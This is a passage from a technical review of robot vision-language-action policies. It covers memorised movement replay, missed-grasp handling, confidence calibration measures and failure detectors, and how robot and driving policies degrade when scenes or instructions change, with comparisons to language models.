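A simpler explanation is that the policy has memorised a sequence of movements and repeats it without checking anything. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper there. It also made nearly the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters.

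However, an arm that replayed a recording would carry on after every miss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA carried on in roughly half of the runs in which its gripper closed on nothing, and π0.5 in no more than a fifth, though some runs may have ended before the arm could carry on. A replay would also be unaffected by lighting, yet OpenVLA succeeded in only 26% of these runs, compared with the 76.5% average that Peng and colleagues report for the standard LIBERO benchmark. The tasks aren't identical, but a difference that large suggests that the images affect what the arm does.

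*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less rigid kind of memorisation. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup almost always reproduced one of the recorded movements, even when its cameras showed a cat or a dog. The policy works like a lookup table: it finds the recorded image closest to the current one, copies the short movement that followed, and then repeats the search. After a missed grasp, the closest recorded image may well show a raised gripper holding a cup, and the next recorded movement would be to carry the cup away. The policy had no language model in it, so if this is what happens, carrying on after a miss need not come from anything the robot shares with chatbots.

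Swann and colleagues found signs of both memorised and more general features in π0.5. In a version trained on LIBERO, they classed about 97% of the features as memorised, meaning tied to particular recordings or scenes. In a version trained on a larger and more varied dataset, the figure was 89%. They trained their classifier on just 30 hand-labelled features, and we can infer little from a count of features about how much each one affects the robot. One of the general features was active while the arm was carrying an object. When the researchers forced it on in three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

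This is good evidence that π0.5 has an internal signal for the carrying stage, and that the signal can drive the arm even when the gripper is empty. It would fit the false-progress account better than plain replay. Researchers would still have to show that the signal comes on by itself after a missed grasp.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested replay more directly. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the policy was doing another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the inserted activity, it went to the new position. The network can evidently replay a path when researchers overwrite its current activity with old activity, but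 its path normally depends on where things are. OpenVLA may be closer to a replay, since its success in Zhou and colleagues' tests collapsed at displacements that π0.5 could still partly handle.

### What a grasp sensor would do

A modular robot can check for a missed grasp by measuring the gap between the gripper's fingers, or the force on them, after the gripper closes. If the fingers have closed completely, they are probably holding nothing, and the robot goes back to the grasping step. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026) describes such a system, which checks the outcome of each grasp and retries a limited number of times. Since the carrying step can't start until the grasp passes the check, transport and place hallucinations should become rare.

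But someone has to build the check for a missed grasp. According to the same paper, most grasping systems that don't use feedback will plan a grasp, execute it once, and then stop or rely on outside supervision. If the next step in such a program is to carry the object, the arm will move to the destination empty after a miss, even if the program uses no neural network. A system can also record the wrong state. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had recorded a side impact that never happened, and it pulled over in response.

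Peng and colleagues added a grasp check to existing VLAs. They trained separate policies for grasping, for carrying and placing, and for retrying. A simple rule switches between them. If the gripper should be holding something but the measured force is close to zero, the retry policy takes over. On a real arm with a suction gripper, the success rate rose from 48.3% to 70.0% for π0.5 and from 26.7% to 51.7% for VLA-Adapter, a smaller model.

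In their simulated tests, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 76.2% of runs with retries switched off. The rate rose to 82.4% when the rule sent the arm back to the ordinary grasping policy, which had no extra practice at retrying, and to 87.6% with that practice. So a little over half of the improvement came from returning the arm to the right stage of the task, where the policy could use a skill it already had.

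A force sensor would stop the arm from leaving without the object, but it can't correct the gripper's aim if the gripper never touches the object. The gripper might then keep closing on air, which was by far the most common kind of hallucination in Lee and colleagues' tests of π0.5. The rule also needs to check whether the gripper is supposed to be closed. When Peng and colleagues removed that check, the rule treated every deliberate release as a dropped object, and the success rate fell from 87.6% to 80.1%.

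A vision-language model can do the checking instead, using a new image after each movement. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes an unsuccessful run in which such a model detected that the gripper was empty and tried again, but kept missing until it ran out of allowed steps. In another unsuccessful run, it wrongly reported that a bowl was centred on a plate when it was towards the edge, and marked the task complete.

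## Whether a robot policy's confidence predicts its success

A grasp sensor detects a miss only after it happens. A well-calibrated policy could give an earlier warning, because its confidence would be low in runs likely to fail. Language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, and if robot policies did the same, they would give few such warnings.

### Where the confidence comes from

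A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Researchers can instead ask the question many times and count how often each answer comes up, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

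OpenVLA provides something similar. It describes each small movement with seven tokens, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper, and calculates probabilities for the possible values of each. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen tokens to get one number:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

π0.5 has no such number by default, because flow matching turns random noise into a movement without assigning probabilities to a list of alternatives.

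Even OpenVLA's probability is only for the next movement, a tiny part of the task, whereas the next token in a multiple-choice question is the whole answer. A robot policy can be about to fail and still assign a high probability to its next movement, because the demonstrators nearly always moved that way. Its confidence can also be low when nothing is wrong. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the policy may give each direction about 50%, although either would work.

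### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the runs into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (runs in group / all runs) × |success rate − average confidence|

The counts in this example are invented:

| Average confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
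|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 25 points | 5 points |

The ECE is 10 percentage points. If the robot had reported 66% confidence in every run, its ECE would be zero because it succeeded in 66 of the 100 runs, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the runs that fail.

Two other measures detect this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The robot in the table scores 0.198, and the robot that always reports 66% scores 0.224. The AUC measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. It is 0.72 for the robot in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the one that always reports 66%.

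### Language models are not all overconfident

GPT-4's calibration worsened in 2023 after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six more recent open models. On average, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and expected calibration error from about 6 points to 22. The models' confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how it was measured, when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own instead of the user's.

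Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why models are well calibrated before post-training much as Kalai and colleagues did: a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by adjusting its confidence. They add that the model can do this only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation. As the explanation predicts, models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so it needn't preserve calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames benchmarks that reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues did.

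Studies disagree about how post-training affects calibration, however. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models and found that post-training improved calibration in the Qwen3 family, and that step-by-step reasoning improved it further. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made calibration much worse in two Qwen3 models. The results may differ because the tests did. Tao and colleagues used harder questions and scored the model's confidence in the answer it gave after some reasoning, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored its confidence in all four answer options.

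Language models also vary widely in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence in their answers to 200 unpublished questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. But five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Predicting that a robot policy will be overconfident like a language model is therefore vague unless the prediction specifies which language model.

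OpenVLA learns by predicting the tokens of recorded actions. Its standard training doesn't include reinforcement learning, which is usually suspected of making language models' confidence less reliable. By Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, OpenVLA's probabilities should be a fair guide to what a demonstrator would have done next, at least in familiar scenes. However, nothing in this training makes those probabilities match the rate at which the robot completes its tasks.

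### Confidence before the arm moves

Zollo and Zemel measured how far a policy's confidence differs from its success rate. They tested four VLAs that output tokens (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Including two compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 runs each. They recorded the confidence before the robot first moved, when it could still call for help without having done any damage.

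The ECE ranged from 4.6 to 38.1 percentage points, with a median of about 11. OpenVLA had the worst result, on LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks where it succeeded in 53.2% of runs. An error that large implies that its average confidence was about 91%, which is severe overconfidence.

NORA had the opposite problem, underconfidence, on a set of tasks with varied objects. It succeeded in 96% of runs and had an ECE of 21 points. Since only 4% of the runs failed, overconfidence can explain at most four of those points, and the rest must be underconfidence. UniVLA was also clearly underconfident on at least one set. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the tokens in these two models correspond less directly to movements, so their probabilities may be less informative about success.

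OpenVLA looks much better calibrated on the other three sets, with ECEs of 6 to 15 points. But if those calibration errors also came from overconfidence, its average confidence was between about 91% and 94% on all four sets, while its success rate ranged from 53% to 88%. OpenVLA would then look well calibrated on easy tasks mainly because it happened to succeed about as often as its nearly constant confidence implied. Zollo and Zemel's checks suggest that this coincidence explains only part of the pattern.

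None of these experiments compared a VLA's calibration with that of the language model it was built from, so the forecast check remains open.

### After a failure, the next movement can still look right

Zollo and Zemel also tracked confidence during the runs. For OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was usually widest. After that, calibration stopped improving or got worse again. Once a failure can't be undone, the chance of success is zero, but the policy may still assign a high probability to its next movement. This could happen when an arm misses its grasp but continues the task, because the carrying movement is the usual one for a raised gripper.

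In one run of a task to put a wine bottle on a rack, the policy's confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the arm later knocked the bottle over. A monitor could have stopped the arm before it touched the bottle if it had been set to act when the arm was close to an object and confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In another run, confidence started equally low but recovered, and the arm succeeded. The same rule would also have interrupted at least one successful run. These examples were hand-picked, and the researchers could calculate the percentage of the task completed only because they knew when each run had ended.

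Two other groups found OpenVLA's token probabilities almost useless for telling failures from successes on LIBERO-10. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, combined the probabilities in four ways and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 on tasks held out for testing. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, got 0.45 using the least certain of the seven tokens. Token probabilities were somewhat better predictors for π0-FAST, another token-based policy that *SAFE* tested, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69.

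A modular robot can have the same problem. Its perception program may correctly identify a bowl with high confidence, but that confidence is little help in predicting whether the gripper will hold the bowl.

### Predicting failure from inside the network

Gu and colleagues found a better signal in the policy's internal activity. When π0-FAST was failing, its activity tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network, SAFE, on successful and failed runs to convert this activity into a failure score. For OpenVLA, SAFE's AUC was about 0.73 on tasks it wasn't trained on. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the better version of SAFE had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

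In some of the failures SAFE caught, the arm missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement. So the network's activity can contain signs of a failure while its output continues the task, much as Alpamayo represented obstacles that it didn't brake for. SAFE was also the best method in tests on a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each.

Gu and colleagues use the scores of successful runs to set SAFE's alarm threshold, which varies over the run, so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which may not be true for new tasks, the main use SAFE is designed for.

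SAFE's score only ranks runs by risk, whereas *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a run will succeed, including for π0.5. The method first uses successful demonstrations to estimate how familiar the current situation is. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every recorded moment in the demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's internal activity. The network can learn the list for a situation that occurs once, but if a situation occurs n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the +1s and −1s mostly cancel. The average squared value of the prediction is then about 1/n, so a large value indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after the robot has lifted an object. A simple formula,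 fitted to completed runs with known outcomes, then converts familiarity into a probability of success.

In simulation, VLAConf had an ECE of 6.2 points for π0.5. Always reporting the average success rate gave a lower ECE of 1.7 points but was less useful, as in the invented example. Its AUC was 0.5, compared with 0.88 for VLAConf, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.094 compared with 0.068.

The results on a real arm are weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. They ran three tasks, 151 runs in all, and concluded that the confidence remained informative:

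| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled the task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The last column is calculated from the success counts. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, and the samples are small. But VLAConf didn't beat the last column on any task, so these scores provide little evidence that VLAConf could predict which individual runs would fail.

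### Training the confidence itself

Godwin changed the policy instead of adding a detector. CalVLA takes moments from a successful and a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through, and compares OpenVLA's confidence in the two. The training penalty is

loss = [max(0, 0.2 − c(success) + c(failure))]²

The training penalty disappears once confidence in the successful run is at least 0.2 higher than in the failed run. After training on 11,378 pairs of successful and failed runs, the AUC for predicting success from the same confidence measure rose from 0.45 to 0.73 on 100 test runs.

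Averaged over three repetitions of the training, the success rate fell from 58% to 55%. One repetition showed no drop, so this may be chance. The loss could also be real, because a failed run can contain many correct movements before the mistake, and the training may lower their probabilities too. A linear classifier that read OpenVLA's internal activity had an AUC of 0.64 and left the policy unchanged. CalVLA's AUC was higher, but the 95% interval for the difference was −0.01 to 0.20, so this could also be chance. Godwin tested only the ranking of runs, not calibration, so an operator still couldn't assume that 80% confidence from CalVLA means an 80% chance of success.

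### Which remedies carry over from language models

Averaging confidence over different wordings of an instruction can also improve calibration in policies that output tokens. Zollo and Zemel had a language model rewrite each instruction in 20 ways and averaged OpenVLA's confidence across the versions, while the arm followed the original instruction. On one set of tasks, this reduced the ECE from 8.8 points to 5.3. The gains for the other three models were small, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly. The method is also slow, taking 713 milliseconds per estimate in Huang and colleagues' tests on a later version of OpenVLA, compared with 65 for VLAConf.

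Recalibration, which adjusts the reported confidence to fit past results, works for both language models and robot policies. *BAS* (2026) reports that recalibration typically cut language models' ECE on a set of factual questions from 60–90 points to low single digits. Errors that large mean the models were wrong most of the time, so recalibration must mostly have lowered their confidence. For robots, Zollo and Zemel found that the seven parts of a movement needed separate corrections, since the ECE of one could be twice that of another. In some cases, correcting each part separately made the overall ECE almost 20% lower than using a single correction for the whole movement.

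In practice, data is harder to collect for a robot policy than for a language model. A developer can easily grade hundreds of written answers, but a robot has to attempt the task each time, and some attempts have to fail. If the lighting or the objects then change, the correction to the policy's confidence may no longer fit.

Classifiers that use a model's internal activity transfer best from language models to robot policies. Gu and colleagues got the idea partly from earlier work that used them to detect hallucinations in language models. The classifiers add less than a millisecond to each decision and don't need action probabilities, so they also work on π0 and π0.5.

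Other remedies require conversation or easy repetition. Current VLAs can't reliably answer a question about their own confidence, so asking for a percentage doesn't work. Presenting a language model's answer as the user's improved calibration in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, but this has no obvious equivalent for VLAs. A language model can answer a question ten times before anyone acts on it, but a robot can't pour the same glass of wine ten times to see how often it spills. It can generate ten versions of its next movement and compare them, but these cover only the next moment, and generating them took π0 about one and a half times as long as generating one.

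### When stopping has a cost

A moving machine has no equivalent of answering "I don't know". Gu and colleagues list stopping, backing up and asking for help as possible responses to an alarm, but each can go wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this changes the use of confidence. Let p be the probability of success, F the cost of failing and S the cost of stopping now. Continuing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, so it is the better choice when

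p > 1 − S/F

Suppose the penalty for breaking a wine bottle is 10, a number invented for illustration, like the others here. While the arm hovers above the bottle, the penalty for stopping is only 1, because someone has to come and look, so the arm should continue only if its chance of success is above 90%. Once it holds the bottle at an awkward angle, the penalty for stopping might be 6, because the bottle could slip before anyone arrives, so the arm should continue if its chance of success is above 40%. At 70% confidence, the arm should therefore stop if it is hovering above the bottle but continue if it is already holding it.

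The threshold therefore has to depend on what the machine is doing, and the confidence has to be a calibrated probability. An operator can use a ranking to choose which of ten robots to check first, but not to decide whether a particular robot should stop. For a car, S can change within seconds. Pulling over on an empty street does little harm, but stopping in a fast lane may be as dangerous as continuing. In that case, even perfect calibration wouldn't help much.

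Refusing a task is least disruptive before the robot first moves, but at that point OpenVLA's confidence hardly seemed to vary with the task's difficulty. Waiting until halfway through gives a better estimate of whether the robot will succeed, but stopping then is more disruptive. A warning that comes too late is useless, as when Tesla's degradation detector alerted drivers immediately before a crash.

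Whether a handover works also depends on who takes over. The Waymo car in Austin asked a person whether the school bus had active signals and got the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested handovers in simulation, letting a stronger policy briefly take over from π0.5 when VLAConf's confidence was low. Helping in 10% of 300 runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while helping in randomly chosen runs raised it only to 89.7%. Helping in 30% of runs raised it to 92.0%, eight fewer successes than helping in 10%. That difference may be chance, though interruptions could also have spoiled some runs that would have succeeded. The researchers chose which runs to help after examining complete recordings made without help, so a robot deciding during a run might not do as well.

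## How policies respond when the scene or the instruction changes

Many of the robot experiments so far used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket or a bowl on a stove. Developers train a policy on recordings of these tasks, then test it on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that the instructions, objects and backgrounds stay the same, and that the objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. A score above 90% is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform in a different kitchen. Two benchmarks released in October 2025, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, change the tasks to test this.

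A drop in success counts as brittleness only if the change should not affect what the policy does. Some of these changes should affect it. If someone moves the bowl, for example, the arm has to reach somewhere else. A policy can therefore fail by reacting to a change it should ignore or by not adjusting when it needs to.

### Seven changes to a familiar task

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, including OpenVLA, three of its variants, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, applying one kind of change at a time. The averages below are calculated from its published scores. The last column shows scores for a newer policy from *StellaVLA* (2026), also trained only on the standard tasks.

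| What changed | Average success of ten policies | Lowest and highest | StellaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 76.5% and 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Camera position or angle | 28.5% | 0.3% and 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5% | 4.1% and 50.3% | 74.8% |
| Blur, fog or other image noise | 50.8% | 12.2% and 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 31.6% and 77.1% | 79.3% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 4.4% and 91.6% | 95.7% |
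| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 26.8% and 83.6% | 95.3% |
| Background | 67.5% | 14.5% and 92.5% | 95.2% |

Fei and colleagues call some of these changes modest, but the camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing far around the scene. Although a person could still do the task from that view, the images would look very different from those in training. Part of the drop is therefore not brittleness in the strict sense. A modular arm would also miss if someone moved its camera without recalibrating it.

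Camera position explains some of the differences between policies. One version of OpenVLA has an extra camera on the arm's wrist, which still has a close view of the object when the main camera moves. This version succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a changed main camera, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. When the researchers blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero. The vision-language models that answered driving questions about black images depended far less on their images.

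LIBERO-Plus results are also harder to interpret because, as *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) notes, most of the benchmark's instructions had the settings of the change being tested added to their text. A policy that failed a test of a new camera angle might therefore have failed because of the odd wording.

Newer policies do much better on this benchmark. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites an average of 85.7% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, with 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. The ΔWAM policy still has difficulty with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects.

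### Reaching for where the object used to be

The layout tests both add unrelated objects to the scene and move the target object. The added objects had little effect on several policies, but moving the target had a large effect. Zhou and colleagues tested new positions separately in LIBERO-PRO. In one of the four sets of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs after the objects changed places, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

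A good average on LIBERO-Plus can hide this failure. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that the policy VLA-JEPA scores 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, but on LIBERO-PRO it scores 97.4% with reworded instructions and only 4.2% with changed positions. The best recent result is from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), whose policy averaged 45.0% across changed positions and changed tasks, compared with 11.0% for π0.5 and 0.3% for π0.

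π0.5 often reaches for the wrong place even when it has located the requested object, so failure to find the object does not fully explain its errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies they tested went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the right object in 42 of 200 runs. In π0.5, but not in π0, the tokens for the object's name still directed attention to the object's new position. Alpamayo similarly planned to drive into obstacles that it represented.

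Zhang and colleagues then separately blocked the two routes through which an instruction can influence π0.5's movement. In the image route, the object's name picks out part of the picture, which guides the arm. In the direct route, the words influence the movement without involving the picture. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs when the objects were in their usual places.

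The researchers used this result to correct the policy without retraining it. They changed each step v of its flow matching to

v(new) = v + a × v(image) − v(direct)

Here v(image) is the part of the step that disappears when the image route is blocked, v(direct) is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, and a sets how much to strengthen the image's influence. In one set of tasks with changed positions, strengthening it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%. This is good evidence that the policy failed because it relied too little on the image. In the recordings, the butter is always in nearly the same place, so the word "butter" is enough to tell the policy where to reach.

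### Ignoring the instruction, or depending on its exact words

A chatbot may change its answer when a user rewords a question without changing its meaning, while some robot policies keep doing the same thing even when the instruction's meaning changes. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions for one variant of OpenVLA, it still succeeded in 81.5% of runs. Rewording had little effect because the policy was barely using the words. When they deleted the instruction altogether, its success on one set of tasks hardly changed, and when they told it to pick up a different object in the same scene, it usually picked up the original one.

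*APT* (2026) explains why training can produce such a policy. Let a be the action, ℓ the instruction and v the image. Then

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The middle term, H(ℓ | v), measures how uncertain the instruction is once the scene is known. If each scene in the training data nearly always goes with the same task, that uncertainty is at most some small number ε. The left-hand term measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known, and it can't exceed H(ℓ | v). A network that ignores the instruction therefore has almost the same training loss as one that uses it, and is simpler to learn. The same reasoning applies to a car that copies its own recent speed, because in both cases one input is nearly enough to predict the action in the recordings.

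Experiments support this account. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy on household tasks without instructions. The policy succeeded in 44.6% of its tests, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, three policies still went to the original one. π0, π0.5 and another policy from the same family did respond to the new instruction, but they usually reached for the place where the newly requested object had been in training, because they had learned to associate words with places more than with objects.

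The exact scores for changed tasks are uncertain. *RageVLA* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which π0.5's score on the changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO rose from 4% to 26% when the instruction came from the task's definition file instead of its file name, so the test caused some of the apparent failures to follow instructions. However, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) used a corrected version of LIBERO-PRO and found the same pattern of failures in another policy, GR00T N1.7.

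Other results look much more like a chatbot's sensitivity to wording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every run when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that policies scoring 97–99% with the standard instructions for one set of tasks fall to 46–76% on a benchmark of paraphrases. π0.5 scores 96% on LIBERO-PRO's reworded instructions, so a high average can hide a phrase that almost always fails.

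Two policies can also get similar scores for opposite reasons. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction hardly affected a policy called ACT, probably because ACT ignored language. π0.5 was more brittle on this test, partly because it used the instruction. On two-armed tasks, it lost 64% of its original success rate when the researchers paraphrased the instruction, and 91% when they replaced it with random words.

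Both kinds of failure probably come from narrow training data. If the scene alone reveals the task, a policy can ignore the instruction. If several tasks share a scene, the policy has to use the instruction, but it can learn the few phrases in the recordings instead of their meaning. Large language models learn from a far wider range of phrasing. Watts and Cui conclude that the policies don't inherit their underlying vision-language models' robustness to changes in wording. If so, testing the original model's language would be a poor way to predict how the robot responds to a new phrase.

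### The same road with something changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the closest driving equivalent. It has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something absent from the usual training scenes, such as a deer in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the road. The tests are closed-loop, with three repetitions for each system.

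| System | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned planner given exact object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based planner given exact simulator data) | 97.0% | 95.3% |

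The seven learned systems lost an average of 15 percentage points. (Gerstenecker and colleagues report 22.8%, which is the drop relative to each system's original score.)

PlanT 2.0 lost the most, even though it received the exact position of every object from the simulator. It resembles the planning part of a modular pipeline with perfect perception, so its failures can't come from misreading camera images. It scored perfectly in one familiar roadworks scene, but removing the traffic cones and leaving the large warning sign reduced its score to zero. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones rather than the blocked lane.

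The rule-based planner's performance barely dropped, but this isn't a fair test of modular driving. The planner received perfect information, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle the new scenes because they use it to check that each scene is solvable. They did not test a complete modular system with hand-written planning and its own perception, so we don't know how one would have done. A planner without rules for hay bales might have driven into them too.

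Small irrelevant changes caused few failures. The four best learned systems usually drove normally past roadworks in another lane or a crowd standing on the pavement, although two slowed by about 10%. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. The systems' score, which combines success and driving quality, fell by 7% when they had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar, by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they needed a behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. A few deliberately deceptive scenes inflate the 54% figure, but PlanT 2.0's score also fell by 70% on roads blocked by ordinary trucks, vans or hay bales.

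In most of these failures, the car kept doing what it had learned after the scene changed in a way that mattered, which is different from brittleness. A robot arm fails in the same way when it reaches for where an object used to be.

SimLingo, a driving policy built on a vision-language model, made an error that looks more like a hallucination. When a group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane, it hit them in 87% of runs, and its text often described a car or cyclist to follow when there was none. Pretraining on language and images didn't protect SimLingo from changes in general. Its performance dropped more than that of HiP-AD and TransFuser++, which don't use a language model, though the systems also differ in other ways, including their sensors.

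### How consistent current language models are

Language models have improved so much that older examples of their brittleness are a poor comparison. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests one skill with different names, layouts or details. Each model answered every question six times.

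The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a group are all correct. If a model gets c of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With one mistake in six tries, this is 5/15, or a third. The score for the group is the product of the results for its four questions, so a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only 33% for that group. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%.

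These numbers can't be compared directly with the robots' success rates, because the strict score requires 16 correct answers in a row. If its failures were independent, a robot policy that succeeds in 85% of altered scenes would succeed 16 times in a row only about 7% of the time. Changing the question made little difference on average. For the 12 best models, the chance of four correct answers in a row differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the original questions and their variants. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the test is harder for language models than a random set of easy questions.

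Some of the remaining failures resemble those of robot policies. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. Similarly, π0.5 failed on "hot plate" but not on "stove". In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. A robot arm that reaches for the place where the butter used to be makes the same kind of mistake. The language models made few errors, and only a small share were of this kind, whereas this mistake was the usual result for all six policies in Zhang and colleagues' test.

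About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, mostly by miscounting objects or misjudging positions and directions. Extra reasoning helped little. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbol tasks but only 3 points on vision. This is a reason to doubt that a model that reasons well about text will judge distances well for a robot. But misreading images doesn't explain PlanT 2.0's failures, because that model received exact positions, or most of π0.5's, because it often seemed to have located the object.

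None of these studies compared a model's consistency on questions with the same model's success in altered physical scenes, so they don't show whether consistency predicts success.

### More varied training makes policies more robust

If narrow training data causes these failures, more varied data should reduce them. Fei and colleagues tested this by retraining a version of OpenVLA on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and added objects. Its average success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The policy mostly became robust to the kinds of change in its new training data. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses for the arm, which the new recordings did not include. The camera angles in training were within a few degrees of those in the test.

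Pretraining on many different tasks seems to have a broader effect. The most careful evidence comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A team at Toyota Research Institute pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, trained them further on a single task, and compared them with policies of the same design trained only on that task. In the real-world trials, the robot operators did not know which policy they were testing.

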